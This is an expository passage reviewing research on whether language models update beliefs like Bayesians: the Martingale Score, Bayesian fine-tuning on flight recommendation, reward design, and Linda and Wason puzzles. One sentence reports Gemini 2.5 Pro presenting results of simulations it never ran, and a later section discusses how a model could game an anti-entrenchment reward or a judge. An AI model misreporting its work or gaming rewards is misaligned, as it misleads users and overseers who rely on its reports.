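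He et al. used three kinds of question. The first came from Metaculus and Polymarket, websites where people predict future events. The second came from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. In the third, the model judged whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper, given the abstract and the reviews. The six models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek's R1 and V3, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Maverick. Each reasoned step by step or debated a copy of itself, with no special instructions, a prompt asking for critical thinking, or a prompt telling it to argue only for what it already believed.

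With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject had a positive slope. The average slope was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.103 for ChangeMyView and 0.086 for paper review, though the paper review average seems to have been calculated without minus signs. With them, it is 0.057. These slopes are for a single step of reasoning. If the same slope held at every step, then after ten steps a credence's distance from the point where no change is expected would be 1.4 times as large in forecasting and 2.7 times as large on ChangeMyView.

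The prompt for critical thinking made little difference. The average slope was 0.072 with that prompt, 0.075 with no special prompt and 0.082 with the one-sided prompt. Debate worked better, at least in forecasting, where 12 of the 18 slopes were negative and none differed significantly from zero. DeepSeek R1, the only one of the six models trained specifically to reason at length, was clearly less entrenched than the others.

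All three negative slopes in step-by-step reasoning came from paper review under the one-sided prompt, where we would expect the most entrenchment. The slopes may be negative because these models argued for the same verdict on every paper. If a model always argues for acceptance, its lowest initial credences have the most room to rise, so the slope is negative even though the reasoning is completely one-sided.

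### Whose expectations count

Reflection concerns the credences a reasoner expects to have later. The regression instead averages over the questions the researchers happened to choose, and the two can give different results.

Suppose a group of people are all 50% confident in a claim. After learning more, a quarter of them are 80% confident and the rest are certain. Everyone has become more confident, but they may all be perfect Bayesians. Each could have expected a 25% chance of becoming certain, a 31% chance of ending at 80% and a 44% chance of seeing the claim refuted, for an average confidence of 50%. Nobody saw it refuted, so they were wrong about what evidence to expect, but they responded correctly to the evidence they got. He et al. describe the martingale property as the defining characteristic of Bayesian rationality, but a regression over real questions tests for it only if the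 model's expectations about evidence are accurate.

A positive slope can even accompany good reasoning. Suppose a model starts with a credence of 0.7 on half of its questions and 0.3 on the other half. After reasoning, it moves to 0.9 and 0.1, and the answer it favours is right 90% of the time. Its credences rose by 0.2 in the first group and fell by 0.2 in the second, so the slope is 0.4/0.4, or 1.0. That is about ten times the average on ChangeMyView and would look like extreme entrenchment. Yet the Brier score improves:

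before: 0.9 × 0.3² + 0.1 × 0.7² = 0.13

after: 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09

The model's final credences are perfectly calibrated, and its only fault was that its first impressions were too cautious.

The example suggests that the score is better read as a test of calibration. Take all the questions on which a model starts at 70%. If its starting credences are calibrated, 70% of these claims are true. If its final credences on the same questions are also calibrated, they must average 70%, so there is no predictable change. A slope that really differs from zero therefore means that the model's starting credences, final credences or both are miscalibrated. The Martingale Score is valuable as a calibration test because it doesn't require the correct answers. But it can't show which credences are miscalibrated, and only miscalibrated final credences would justify calling the model stubborn.

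Credences can also change predictably when the slope is zero. If every credence rose by ten points, the slope would be zero because the whole rise would appear in β₀. Haley, who solves word puzzles in Dorst's example, starts every puzzle at 50%, so her slope can't be calculated, even though her average credence rises to 58%.

*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* describes another of Dorst's examples, in which someone is 50% confident that abortion is wrong and 50% confident that guns increase safety. He expects to become either a Republican who believes both claims or a Democrat who believes neither. Although he can't predict his view on either question, he can predict that he will become more confident that the claims are either both true or both false. A separate regression on each claim would not detect this predictable change.

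Another test comes from the economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019), who showed in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* that a Bayesian's credences should move, on average, by as much as the Bayesian's uncertainty falls. Movement is the squared change in credence, and the uncertainty of a credence b is b(1 − b). A reasoner who goes from 50% to 80% and back has moved by 0.18 without becoming any more certain, and someone who does this regularly is overreacting. The model in the example above has the opposite problem, since its credences moved by only 0.04 while its uncertainty fell by 0.12, from 0.21 to 0.09. This test detects both vacillation and entrenchment, but it too assumes that the reasoner knows what evidence to expect.

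Asking the model for its own probabilities avoids that assumption. *BASIL* (2025), a study of models' tendency to agree with users, asks a model for its credence in a claim, and for the probability of some evidence if the claim is true and if it is false. Bayes' rule then gives the credence the model should have after seeing the evidence. If the model answers 30%, 80% and 20%, that credence is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or 63%. If the model then gives a different figure, its answers are inconsistent with each other, whatever the true probabilities are. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) ran a related test on models that had only been pretrained, and found that larger and more capable models were more consistent.

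### Reading credences off a text

Because models often report their confidence unreliably, He and colleagues had GPT-4o judge each piece of reasoning instead of asking the models for their credences. GPT-4o wrote down a probability after every step, under instructions to give its own assessment "as an independent third-party observer". The score therefore measures how the reasoning changes GPT-4o's probability estimates. This matters in practice because people who read a chatbot's answer are in the same position as the judge. The score is weaker evidence about what the model that produced the reasoning believed at each step, if it believed anything.

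The judge could produce a positive slope even without entrenchment. People often list considerations on both sides before stating their view, and models have learned to write the same way. Suppose a model is 80% confident in some claims and 20% confident in others throughout, but its openings sound so tentative that the judge rates them as 65% and 35%. The judge will then record a 15-point rise in the first group and a 15-point fall in the second, giving a slope of 1.0. Much smaller errors could produce the slopes in the study. If the judge's rating of each step were 10% closer to 50% than its rating of the next, the slope would be 0.11, slightly above the average on ChangeMyView.

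Random errors have the opposite effect. When the judge reads a starting credence too high by chance, its next reading will tend to be lower, and this looks like a change of mind. For a model whose credences change unpredictably, as they should, the measured slope would be:

slope = −(variance of the judge's errors) / (variance of the measured starting credences)

If true starting credences have a standard deviation of 20 points and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 10, the slope is −0.01/0.05, or −0.2. Real entrenchment could therefore be worse than the study found. However, the judge read all the steps of an argument at once. If it misread them all in the same direction, the errors would largely cancel when the researchers took differences.

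To check the judge, He and colleagues compared GPT-4o's readings with those of three other models and two people. The correlations were between 0.72 and 0.88, which is good for a task of this kind. But the correlations measure only how well the judges agreed on which passages sounded more confident. They would be just as high if every judge read the openings as more tentative than they were. A better check would be to choose a credence in advance, have a model write out reasoning for it, and see whether the judge recovers the same number from the first paragraph as from the last.

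The models could also be defended as rational. Between steps, they receive no new outside evidence and only reason further about what they have already read. An ideal Bayesian would have completed that reasoning before the first step. For a less than ideal reasoner, finding a good argument is clear evidence, while failing to find one is ambiguous, and Dorst's theorem permits some predictable drift under those conditions. This defence would require showing that the models recognized arguments for their first opinion more easily than arguments against it, and that following the supporting arguments made the models more accurate.

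### Did the entrenched models do worse?

In forecasting, where the answers eventually become known, steeper slopes went with worse Brier scores. He and his colleagues plotted the size of the slope against the score for each combination of model, prompt and way of reasoning, using more than 100 questions for each. At a slope of zero, the typical score was just under the 0.25 that a forecaster gets by always answering 50%. At a slope of 0.04, it was worse than 0.25. The link remained after the researchers accounted for differences between models, prompts and ways of reasoning.

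This is the best evidence that the slopes reflect a real fault. If reasoning had usually corrected overcautious first impressions, as in the example where the slope is 1.0, we would expect steeper slopes to go with better forecasts. A judge's errors in reading tentative openings would have no obvious connection with accuracy. It seems more likely that reasoning made many of the models overconfident.

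He and colleagues also found that reasoning moved credences slightly closer to the truth on average, but they measured this by the absolute difference between credence and outcome, which, unlike the Brier score, rewards overconfidence. Comparing the Brier scores of the starting and final credences on the same forecasting questions would be more useful. If the final credences scored worse, the reasoning would clearly be at fault.

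The researchers did not establish a link between slope and accuracy in paper review. They suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy to serve as right answers, citing an experiment at a 2021 conference in which two independent committees' decisions had a correlation of only 0.58. ChangeMyView has no right answers to check against. Average slopes were steeper in both subjects than in forecasting, but the claim that steeper slopes indicate bad reasoning is based on the forecasting results.

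### Tests with a known right answer

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by inventing a small world and telling the model everything about it. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) made up eight classes of protein, with fictional names and properties, and six experiments for telling them apart. They gave the model the starting probability of each class and the exact probabilities of every experimental result. After each experiment, the model gave new credences, which the researchers compared with the exact Bayesian ones.

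Without reasoning before answering, all five models ended up giving the correct class a probability at least 30 percentage points below that of an ideal Bayesian that chose its own experiments. The three newer models also had a reasoning mode, and with it their credences were almost exactly right. They set up Bayes' rule correctly, and their remaining errors were in arithmetic. In a harder version, the probabilities had no exact formula and had to be estimated by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the need for simulation, but without a way to run code it reported results from simulations it had never run. With a Python tool, it ran them and matched the ideal Bayesian.

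Filbry and colleagues also asked models for the probabilities of related events, such as a film scoring above one threshold or another. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, the answers were incoherent in more than half of the 30 cases for almost every model and rule. When they asked all the questions in one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were incoherent in only 10% of cases, and a version of Gemma 4's in one case out of 30. The models could evidently apply the rules of probability, but their credences were not stable from one conversation to the next.

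Current models can therefore update almost perfectly when given the probabilities. In forecasting and political argument nobody supplies them, so the models have to judge the strength of the evidence themselves, and they can give it too much weight or too little. *AutoDiscovery* (2025) describes a model that started with a strong belief in a hypothesis, then read 25 facts supporting it and 25 contradicting it. Its credence fell to 0.51, about where it would be with no prior belief, while a formal Bayesian calculation gave 0.74. In Ilanyan and Jain's *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, an older Llama model playing poker made too little use of what its opponent's moves revealed.

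The first of these results seems to contradict He and colleagues' finding that models held too firmly to their opinions, but both may have the same cause. A model's earlier reasoning is part of the text it reads when it writes the next step. If models give too much weight to any text they are reading, they will overreact both to facts supplied by someone else and to their own arguments.

Violating the martingale property does not always make a model's predictions less accurate. *From Drift to Coherence* had models answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, and found that their probabilities drifted at first even though the models had learned nothing new. *LLMs are Bayesian, in Expectation, not in Realization* (2025) reports that transformers, the kind of neural network behind language models, systematically violate the property and still predict about as well as possible on average.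 A violation is a reason to check a model's accuracy, which has to be measured separately.

### Copying an ideal Bayesian

Invented worlds are also useful for training. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) had models recommend flights to simulated users. In each of five rounds, the model saw three flights that differed in price, duration, departure time and number of stops. It recommended one and then learned which one the user chose. The users never stated their preferences, so the model had to infer them from the users' choices.

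Each of the 624 possible users had a fixed set of preferences. An ideal Bayesian started by treating them all as equally likely. After each round, it ruled out those who would have chosen a different flight and recommended the flight with the highest expected value for the rest. It picked the user's favourite 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five, compared with 33% for guessing.

Untrained models hardly learned from the users' choices. Gemma 2, a small model from Google, was right 37% of the time after both one round and five. Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the leading models of its time, improved from 45% to 51%. People who took the same role improved from 39% to 47%. Neither asking the models to reason step by step nor extending the task to 30 rounds meaningfully improved their results.

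Qiu and colleagues then trained two versions of each of three small models. One version learned from conversations in which the assistant always recommended the right flight. The other learned from conversations in which the assistant was the ideal Bayesian, which is often wrong, especially in the early rounds. The researchers call the second method Bayesian teaching. They trained the models only on flights but also tested them on choosing hotels and on shopping for real products from their descriptions.

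| Task and model | Untrained | Trained on right answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights, Gemma | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Flights, Llama | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Flights, Qwen | 37% | 53% | 68% |
| Hotels, Gemma | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Hotels, Llama | 41% | 56% | 65% |
| Hotels, Qwen | 36% | 48% | 59% |
| Shopping, Gemma | 54% | 61% | 73% |
| Shopping, Llama | 59% | 63% | 70% |
| Shopping, Qwen | 43% | 66% | 69% |

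(Accuracy after the final round.)

On all three tasks, the models learned more from an ideal Bayesian's guesses than from the right answers. This is surprising, but a plausible explanation is that the right answers are noisier. After one round, the evidence still fits many different users, so the right answer depends partly on which of them the model happens to be talking to. A model trained on right answers has to work out from thousands of examples which recommendation the evidence supports, whereas the ideal Bayesian makes that recommendation every time. With unlimited examples, the right answers should teach the same thing, because the noise would average out.

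The shopping results matter most for practical use. Nobody can specify an ideal Bayesian reasoner for a shop with real products, because customers might want too many different things. Training on the flight task still improved the models' performance on the shopping task, though not to the level of models trained on shopping itself.

### Why hardly anyone would dispute the norm here

Defenders of human reasoning have little to object to in this training. The researchers created the users, so the starting probabilities and the way users choose are facts about the simulation. Even Gigerenzer's doubts about the probability of single events don't apply, because each probability is a frequency in a known population. Reflection and the regression no longer differ either, because the belief the ideal Bayesian expects to hold later equals its average later belief over the 624 users. A predictable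 drift would therefore be a mistake by any standard. On average, the most rational recommendations are also the most accurate.

People have limited mental resources for keeping track of four preferences over five rounds, which could excuse those who reached only 47%. This defence gives a developer no reason to leave a model at 37% when training can bring it to 76%.

The ideal Bayesian is a less reliable standard for real customers. Qiu and colleagues also recruited 500 people to state their preferences and then choose flights. The participants' choices often didn't match their stated preferences, although the ideal Bayesian model was built on the assumption that they always would. Its accuracy fell well below the 81% it reached with simulated users, and the models trained to copy it outperformed it. The problem was due to false assumptions rather than a flaw in Bayes' rule.

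The untrained models also did surprisingly well with real people, even though they still didn't learn from one round to the next. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* gives an example of their shortcuts, which is to assume that everyone wants the cheapest option. This works well for real people but poorly for the simulated users, who are as likely to prefer expensive flights as cheap ones. Gigerenzer would say that the simulation was the wrong environment for the shortcut. Bayesian teaching still helped the models adapt to individual people. Models trained this way always beat those trained on right answers, but they beat the untrained ones only in some model families.

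### Having a belief and using it

A model could learn to imitate a Bayesian's recommendations without forming anything like a Bayesian's credences. To test this, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of the trained versions of Gemma in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*. The version trained on Bayesian guesses agreed with the ideal Bayesian 84% of the time, against 69% for the version trained on right answers. Its mistakes were also more sensible. When it disagreed with the ideal Bayesian, it gave the Bayesian's second choice an average probability of 52% and the third 17%, compared with 48% and 26% for the other version.

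The researchers could read estimates of the user's preferences from activity in the middle layers of both models, more accurately in the one trained on Bayesian guesses. They then transplanted that model's estimates into the other model. The recipient's recommendations improved but were still worse than the Bayesian-trained model's, which suggests that it had been making poor use of the information it already had about the user. *BayesBench* (Jiang and Efroni, 2026) found a similar gap in seven models without this training. Larger models were better at inferring hidden facts from a conversation, but this did not reliably improve their predictions of what would happen next.

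If the problem is that a model doesn't act on its beliefs, a developer can reward the action directly. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) trains models in a simulation that can calculate the exact Bayesian credence at every turn. The main part of the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a teacher acting on that credence would have made the same move. In one example, a model that answers before it has enough evidence gets −7.42, meaning the teacher would do this about six times in 10,000. An unnecessary check brings only a small penalty for the lost time, so the model learns mainly not to answer too early.

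### Turning the score into a reward

Both of these training methods depend on a simulation in which the right credence is known. The Martingale Score needs neither a simulation nor an answer key, and He and colleagues suggest turning it into a training objective as a further test of the score. If training a model to have a flatter slope also improved its Brier score, that would be evidence that the slope measures something important.

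But a model can flatten its slope in good ways or bad ones. The earlier model, which moves from 0.7 to 0.9 and from 0.3 to 0.1 and is right 90% of the time, could improve by starting at 0.9 and 0.1. It could also reason as before but stay at 0.7 and 0.3, which would worsen its final Brier score from 0.09 to 0.13. Both changes bring the slope to zero, so they would earn the same reward. The second is probably easier to learn, because a model that never updates always has a slope of zero. A reward against entrenchment could therefore produce a completely entrenched model.

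If the reward favoured the lowest slope instead of the flattest, the best strategy would be to finish at 50% whatever the starting credence, which gives a slope of −1. This resembles the mistake in *AutoDiscovery*, where the model dropped a strong belief after reading balanced evidence. Since the credences come from a judge, a model could also learn to write in an even tone throughout, whatever it had found in its reasoning.

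The usual remedy is to combine such a reward with one for accuracy. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) does this for prompts that push a model towards a particular answer. When the suggested answer is wrong, the model gets a bonus for answering correctly and a penalty for following the suggestion. It gets no bonus for agreeing when the suggestion is right, because that could teach it to follow every suggestion. A separate reward for correct answers stops it from contradicting suggestions at random.

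That remedy requires known answers. Forecasting questions have them, but there a developer can apply a Brier penalty directly to the model's credences before and after reasoning. A model that learned to be calibrated at both points, with final credences that were calibrated whatever its initial ones had been, would have a slope of zero without being rewarded for it. On ChangeMyView, developers can measure only the slope, so nothing would stop the model from reaching zero by one of the bad routes.

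It would therefore be more sensible to train on forecasting questions with the Brier score and use the Martingale Score on ChangeMyView only for evaluation. If the slope there also fell, the developer would have some reason to think that better reasoning habits had carried over to questions without an answer key, because training would not have rewarded the model for faking the drop.

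## The Linda problem, the Wason cards and bias benchmarks

The flight-recommendation task had undisputed right answers because the researchers had invented the customers. Most tests for cognitive bias use short puzzles that psychologists wrote for people. Defenders of human reasoning reject the answer keys to some of the most famous ones, including the Linda problem, which tests a rule of probability, and the Wason cards, which test a rule of logic. Benchmarks for language models now combine the results of many such puzzles into a score for bias or rationality, so an error in an answer key also distorts the score.

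### Linda the bank teller

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) gave subjects a description of a woman named Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. The subjects had to choose the more probable of two statements: that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and an active feminist.

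The second statement was the choice of 85% of them. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second can't be more probable than the first:

P(teller and feminist) = P(teller) × P(feminist | teller) ≤ P(teller)

Psychologists call judging a combination of claims more probable than one of its parts the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman explained it by resemblance, as they had explained people's answers about engineers and lawyers. On their account, people make this mistake about Linda because she sounds more like a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

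The dispute is about whether the subjects were giving probabilities for the two statements as written, not about the rule itself. Someone who sees both statements may take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller but not a feminist, since the other option already covers feminists. On that reading, the popular answer is probably right. But people still make the error when the wording excludes that reading. *Good Guesses* (Dorst and Mandelkern, 2021) cites experiments that used phrases such as "Linda is a bank teller, whether or not she is a feminist".

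Tversky and Kahneman also gave the two statements in a pair to separate groups, so that nobody could contrast them. One group estimated the probability of a flood somewhere in North America in 1983 that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other estimated the probability of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood, and its estimates were higher on average. As the online essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out about a similar experiment, people who see only one statement can't be reading it as excluding the other. But because each person gave only one estimate, no individual broke the rule. The first group may not have thought of an earthquake, and overlooking a possible cause is a different mistake from judging a combination more probable than one of its parts.

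Another defence is that "probable" has several everyday senses, such as "plausible". The error becomes much rarer if the experimenter says that 100 people fit Linda's description and asks how many are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers. Gigerenzer's side attributed this to "how many" having only one sense, which would mean that most subjects never made a mistake about probability. Kahneman and Tversky thought that subjects did make a mistake, and that counting people helped them notice it by making it easier to see that one group lies inside the other.

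### Guesses that say more

Dorst and Mandelkern offer a different defence, based on the same account of guessing they use to explain why people give narrow ranges. Suppose Latif is choosing between four law schools, and past applicants with the same choice went to Yale 38% of the time, Harvard 30%, Stanford 20% and NYU 12%. "Yale" is a natural guess about where he will go, while "not Yale" is a strange one, even though it is more likely to be true (62%). "Yale or Harvard" also sounds fine, but "Yale, Stanford or NYU" sounds odd, though it is slightly more probable (70% against 68%).

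They explain these patterns by the balance between accuracy and informativeness, which they express as a formula. A guess earns nothing if it is false, and if it is true, it earns more for ruling out more possibilities:

value of a guess = P(guess) × J^Q

Q is the share of possible answers that the guess rules out, and J, which is at least 1, is the weight the guesser puts on informativeness. When J is 1, only probability matters, and the best guess is that Latif will go to one of the four. The best guess narrows as J grows. "Yale or Harvard" is best when J is between 2.80 and 10.25, and "Yale" is best above that.

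The same formula applies to Linda. She may or may not be a feminist and may or may not be a bank teller, which makes four possibilities. "Teller" rules out half of them and "feminist teller" rules out three-quarters. If the probability of "teller" is 0.10 and that of "feminist teller" is 0.08, their values are:

teller: 0.10 × J^(1/2)

feminist teller: 0.08 × J^(3/4)

The longer guess scores higher when J^(1/4) is greater than 0.10/0.08, or 1.25, which means J must exceed about 2.44. At a weight of 5, "teller" scores 0.22 and "feminist teller" scores 0.27. This is a modest weight, since J must exceed 10 to make "Yale" the best guess about Latif.

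"Feminist teller" is still a poor guess about Linda. If there is an 80% chance that she is a feminist, "feminist" alone is worth 1.79 at the same weight, and "feminist teller" would be worth more only at a weight above 10,000. This fits the order people usually choose when they can rank all three, with "feminist" first, "feminist teller" second and "teller" last.

The Experimental Philosophy Blog (2025) reports a test of the general theory in which people guessed the colour of a ball drawn from a box of 12. When nine balls were one colour and three other colours had one each, most people named a single colour. When the four colours had six, three, two and one, about half named one colour and half named two. The formula makes naming one colour the best guess for the first box when J is above about 1.5, and for the second when J is above about 5. Both results fit the formula if roughly half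 of people have a J above 5. This is good evidence about how people guess, but it doesn't show that they are guessing when someone asks them for a probability.

The conjunction experiments themselves are more useful for that. The formula implies that people will make the error more often when the added claim is more likely. In an experiment by Tentori and Crupi, subjects compared "Mark is a scientist" with "Mark is a scientist and will win the lottery". The more of the lottery's 100 tickets Mark held, the more often people ranked the second statement higher. In another study, 56% of people committed the fallacy with two unrelated predictions, one about a state governor raising taxes and one about an actress winning an Academy Award. Resemblance explains that result poorly, because there is no character sketch for the combination to resemble.

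But the formula can't explain every error in the lottery experiment. It favours the longer statement only if the weight is above 16 when Mark has 50 tickets, and above 625 when he has 20. Some people made the error even then, so carelessness or some other cause must have played a part. In *Good Guesses as Accuracy-Specificity Tradeoffs*, Skipper keeps the idea of a trade-off but argues that this formula breaks some plausible constraints on good guesses, and proposes a different formula.

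Dorst and Mandelkern also use their account to explain why counting helps. Saying that ten of the 100 people are bank tellers rules out as many alternatives as saying that eight are feminist bank tellers, so the more detailed description has no advantage. The flood experiment is awkward for this explanation, because its subjects gave numbers too. The best reply is probably that people can use a probability scale to rate how good a guess is, but can't use a count of people that way.

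### When money depends on the answer

Tversky and Kahneman had considered a defence of this kind, but thought people were unlikely to take a request to rank statements by probability as a request to rank them by informational value. Dorst and Mandelkern answer that people compare guesses all the time, and that someone who asks what is "likely" in everyday conversation is usually asking for a guess. They repeat a story from the writer Michael Lewis in which a student shouted "You just asked for my opinion!" after Kahneman told a class that it had broken a fundamental rule of logic.

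That reply is harder to accept when people are betting. Suppose a bet on either statement about Linda pays $10. With the probabilities above, the bet on "teller" is worth $1.00 on average and the bet on "feminist teller" $0.80, because the "teller" bet also pays if Linda is a teller but not a feminist. The more informative statement doesn't pay more, yet some people in several studies still bet on it. Dorst and Mandelkern accept that this is a mistake. They suggest that people pick a scenario they take seriously and plan within it, which saves effort but sometimes leads them to bet on too specific a guess. They add that doctors tend to commit the fallacy when proposing diagnoses, which presumably affects the procedures they choose. *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?* likewise argues that the error is robust, affects experts as well as laypeople and can have serious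 consequences.

The defence therefore works only for some versions of the task. People can reasonably give the more informative answer when asked for an impression of Linda, but not when they are choosing a bet or stating a probability that someone else will act on.

A language model that gives the textbook answer may only have recognised the puzzle. *Analyzing Large language models chatbots* (Peruchini and Teixeira, 2024) tested the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini in April 2024 on the two-option Linda problem and a new problem with the same structure. The new problem described Mary, a vegetarian student of natural sciences who jogs and has three dogs, and asked whether she was more likely to be a waitress or a waitress active in the environmental cause. Each chatbot answered each problem 68 times. ChatGPT was right 98.5% of the time about Linda and 42.6% about Mary. Gemini was right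 92.6% of the time about Linda and 58.8% about Mary. Another 32.4% of Gemini's replies about Mary were inconclusive, which included calling the two options equally probable. The chatbots often mentioned the original problem when answering about Linda.

The prompts labelled the task as a probability test, so the models had less reason to guess than Tversky and Kahneman's subjects did. Models in 2026 make the error far less often. The comparison still matters for benchmark design, because ChatGPT would have appeared almost free of the fallacy on a test with only the Linda problem.

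### The Wason cards

The psychologist Peter Wason devised the other famous puzzle in the 1960s. In one version, four cards show an ace, a king, a two and a seven. The subject has to say which cards to turn over to test the rule that if a card has an ace on one side, it has a two on the other. The logical answer is the ace and the seven, because only an ace paired with something other than a two can break the rule. Turning over the two doesn't help, because the rule allows anything on the back of a two.

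Very few people get this right. Johnson-Laird and Wason reported in 1970 that 4% of participants chose the logical pair, 46% chose the cards that match the rule's two parts (here the ace and the two), and 33% chose only the first of these. Even academic mathematicians have scored below 50%.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection*, Oaksford and Chater (1994) argued that the usual choice is rational for someone who treats the rule as a claim about the world and wants to learn as much as possible about it. Such a person compares the hypothesis that every ace has a two on the back with the hypothesis that aces and twos are unrelated, so that an ace is no more likely than any other card to have a two on the back. The value of turning a card is how much they expect it to reduce their uncertainty about which hypothesis is true.

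If both hypotheses start at 50%, the uncertainty is one bit, the same as for a fair coin. The table gives the expected reduction in uncertainty, in bits, for each card, first when aces and twos are fairly rare and then when they are common. The totals of aces and twos are the same under both hypotheses.

| Card | 10% aces, 20% twos | 50% aces, 80% twos |
|---|---|---|
| Ace | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Two | 0.15 | 0.01 |
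| Seven (not a two) | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| King (not an ace) | 0.01 | 0.03 |

With the rarer cards, half of all twos have an ace on the back if the rule holds and only a tenth do if it doesn't, so the two is well worth turning. A seven never has an ace on the back if the rule holds and has one only a tenth of the time if it doesn't, so turning it usually reveals little. The best cards to turn are the ace and the two, which are the ones people tend to choose. Oaksford and Chater think people generally assume that such properties are rare, because most everyday categories, such as ravens or black objects, cover only a small share of things.

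When the properties are common, the seven becomes the most informative card, so the account makes a testable prediction. People's choices do change in experiments that vary how common the properties are, and *Cognitive bias in large language models* counts this in the account's favour. Evans and Over objected that the original model could not fit some of these data and was also wrong about the norm. Oaksford and Chater replied in *Rational explanation of the selection task* (1996) that a modified model fits the data and that an equivalent measure of information answers the objection about the norm. They also rejected Laming's argument that a correct Bayesian analysis agrees with logic.

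If the rule covers a large population and the four cards are only a sample, turning over the 2 can provide evidence for it. If the rule covers only these four cards, turning over the 2 can't show that it is false, and the logical answer is the only good one. Wason asked his subjects which cards they would have to turn over to discover whether the experimenter was lying about the cards, which suggests the narrower reading. Oaksford and Chater convincingly explain why people choose as they do, but it is less clear that the choice is right for the question Wason asked.

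The dispute does not arise when the rule is a familiar social one. If the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16", most people check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. Because the task is to catch rule-breakers, those are the right people to check on any account of rationality.

### Belief bias and an early language model

People also let their beliefs affect how they judge logical arguments, a tendency psychologists call belief bias. For example, an argument might start from the premises that every student reads and that some readers write essays, and conclude that some students write essays. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because the readers who write essays might all be non-students. Evans and colleagues found in 1983 that people accepted such invalid arguments about 90% of the time when the conclusion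 was believable.

A Bayesian can defend part of it. Thorstad points out that on a probabilistic view, a good inference should leave its conclusion probable, and one that was probable beforehand usually stays probable. That justifies confidence that some students write essays, but not the judgment that the argument is valid, which depends on whether the premises establish the conclusion.

*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning* (Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues, 2022) tested Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, on both kinds of problem. Like people, the model called arguments with believable conclusions valid about 90% of the time, whether or not they were valid. But when it had to pick the valid conclusion from a list of all possible conclusions, it was right 70% to 80% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. It could evidently follow the logic to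 some extent when the question was asked differently.

On the Wason cards, Chinchilla did well with realistic rules, such as one requiring skydivers to have a parachute. With arbitrary or nonsense rules, it did no better than picking two cards at random, which gives the logical pair one time in six. Thorstad suggests that Chinchilla, like people on Oaksford and Chater's account, was treating the task as a question about probability and answering it well. In support, he reports that five rounds of further training shifted its answers towards the logical ones, which would show that it could follow the logical reading once training had indicated that the researchers wanted it.

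The experiment supports this less well than Thorstad supposes. Dasgupta and colleagues put five solved examples in the prompt rather than training the model further. This brought accuracy close to 100% on the simplest task, which involved inferences such as "if seas are bigger than puddles, then puddles are smaller than seas". On the Wason cards, the examples helped mainly with realistic rules. Accuracy on arbitrary and nonsense rules stayed low whatever kind of example the researchers used.

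Chinchilla's errors were also of the wrong kind for the rational defence. In most conditions, it wrongly chose the equivalent of the king about as often as the equivalent of the two. On Oaksford and Chater's account, with rare properties, the king is the least informative card of all. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, found the same difference when they compared several models with people. The people tended to choose the two matching cards, while the models made that mistake less often and chose the king's equivalent more often. (The exact pattern depended somewhat on how the researchers scored the models' answers.)

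The researchers also changed a sensible rule so that passengers flying abroad had to show a driving licence instead of a passport. Chinchilla mostly answered as if the rule still required a passport, which is hard to defend on any norm. A person might do this assuming the change was a misprint, but a model that checks documents would be enforcing a rule it had not been given.

### How the benchmarks score a bias

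A reader can look at the wrong answers to a single puzzle and judge whether they make sense. A benchmark with thousands of items needs an automatic marking rule, which builds in a norm of correct reasoning.

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 biases with 30,000 tests. They chose the biases mainly by how often publications on management mention them, which says little about whether the norm behind each is sound. Each test has two versions that differ only in a feature meant to trigger the bias. In one, a manager decides what percentage of a budget to spend on a promotion. In the other, the same question follows a prompt asking whether the manager intends to spend more than 87%. The score compares how far each answer lies from a reference value:

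score = k × (distance of control answer − distance of treatment answer) / larger of the two distances

The norm here is consistency. The added feature should make no difference, so an unbiased model scores zero. One advantage of this method is that nobody has to know the right budget, and random variation in the answers should cancel out over many tests. But the size of the score is hard to interpret because it is a share of the remaining distance to the reference value, so a smaller change in the answer can produce a larger score. Suppose k is 1 and the reference value is the 87% in the question. A model that moves from 50% to 70% scores 0.54, while a model that moves only from 80% to 90% scores 0.57 because it started so close to 87%.

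*The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models for eight biases. Psychologists helped write 220 scenarios, which the researchers varied to produce 27,500 prompts. They labelled each answer as biased, unbiased or unrelated, regardless of whether it was correct. A model's score is the share of its answers that were not biased. Models gave the biased answer between 17.8% and 57.3% of the time.

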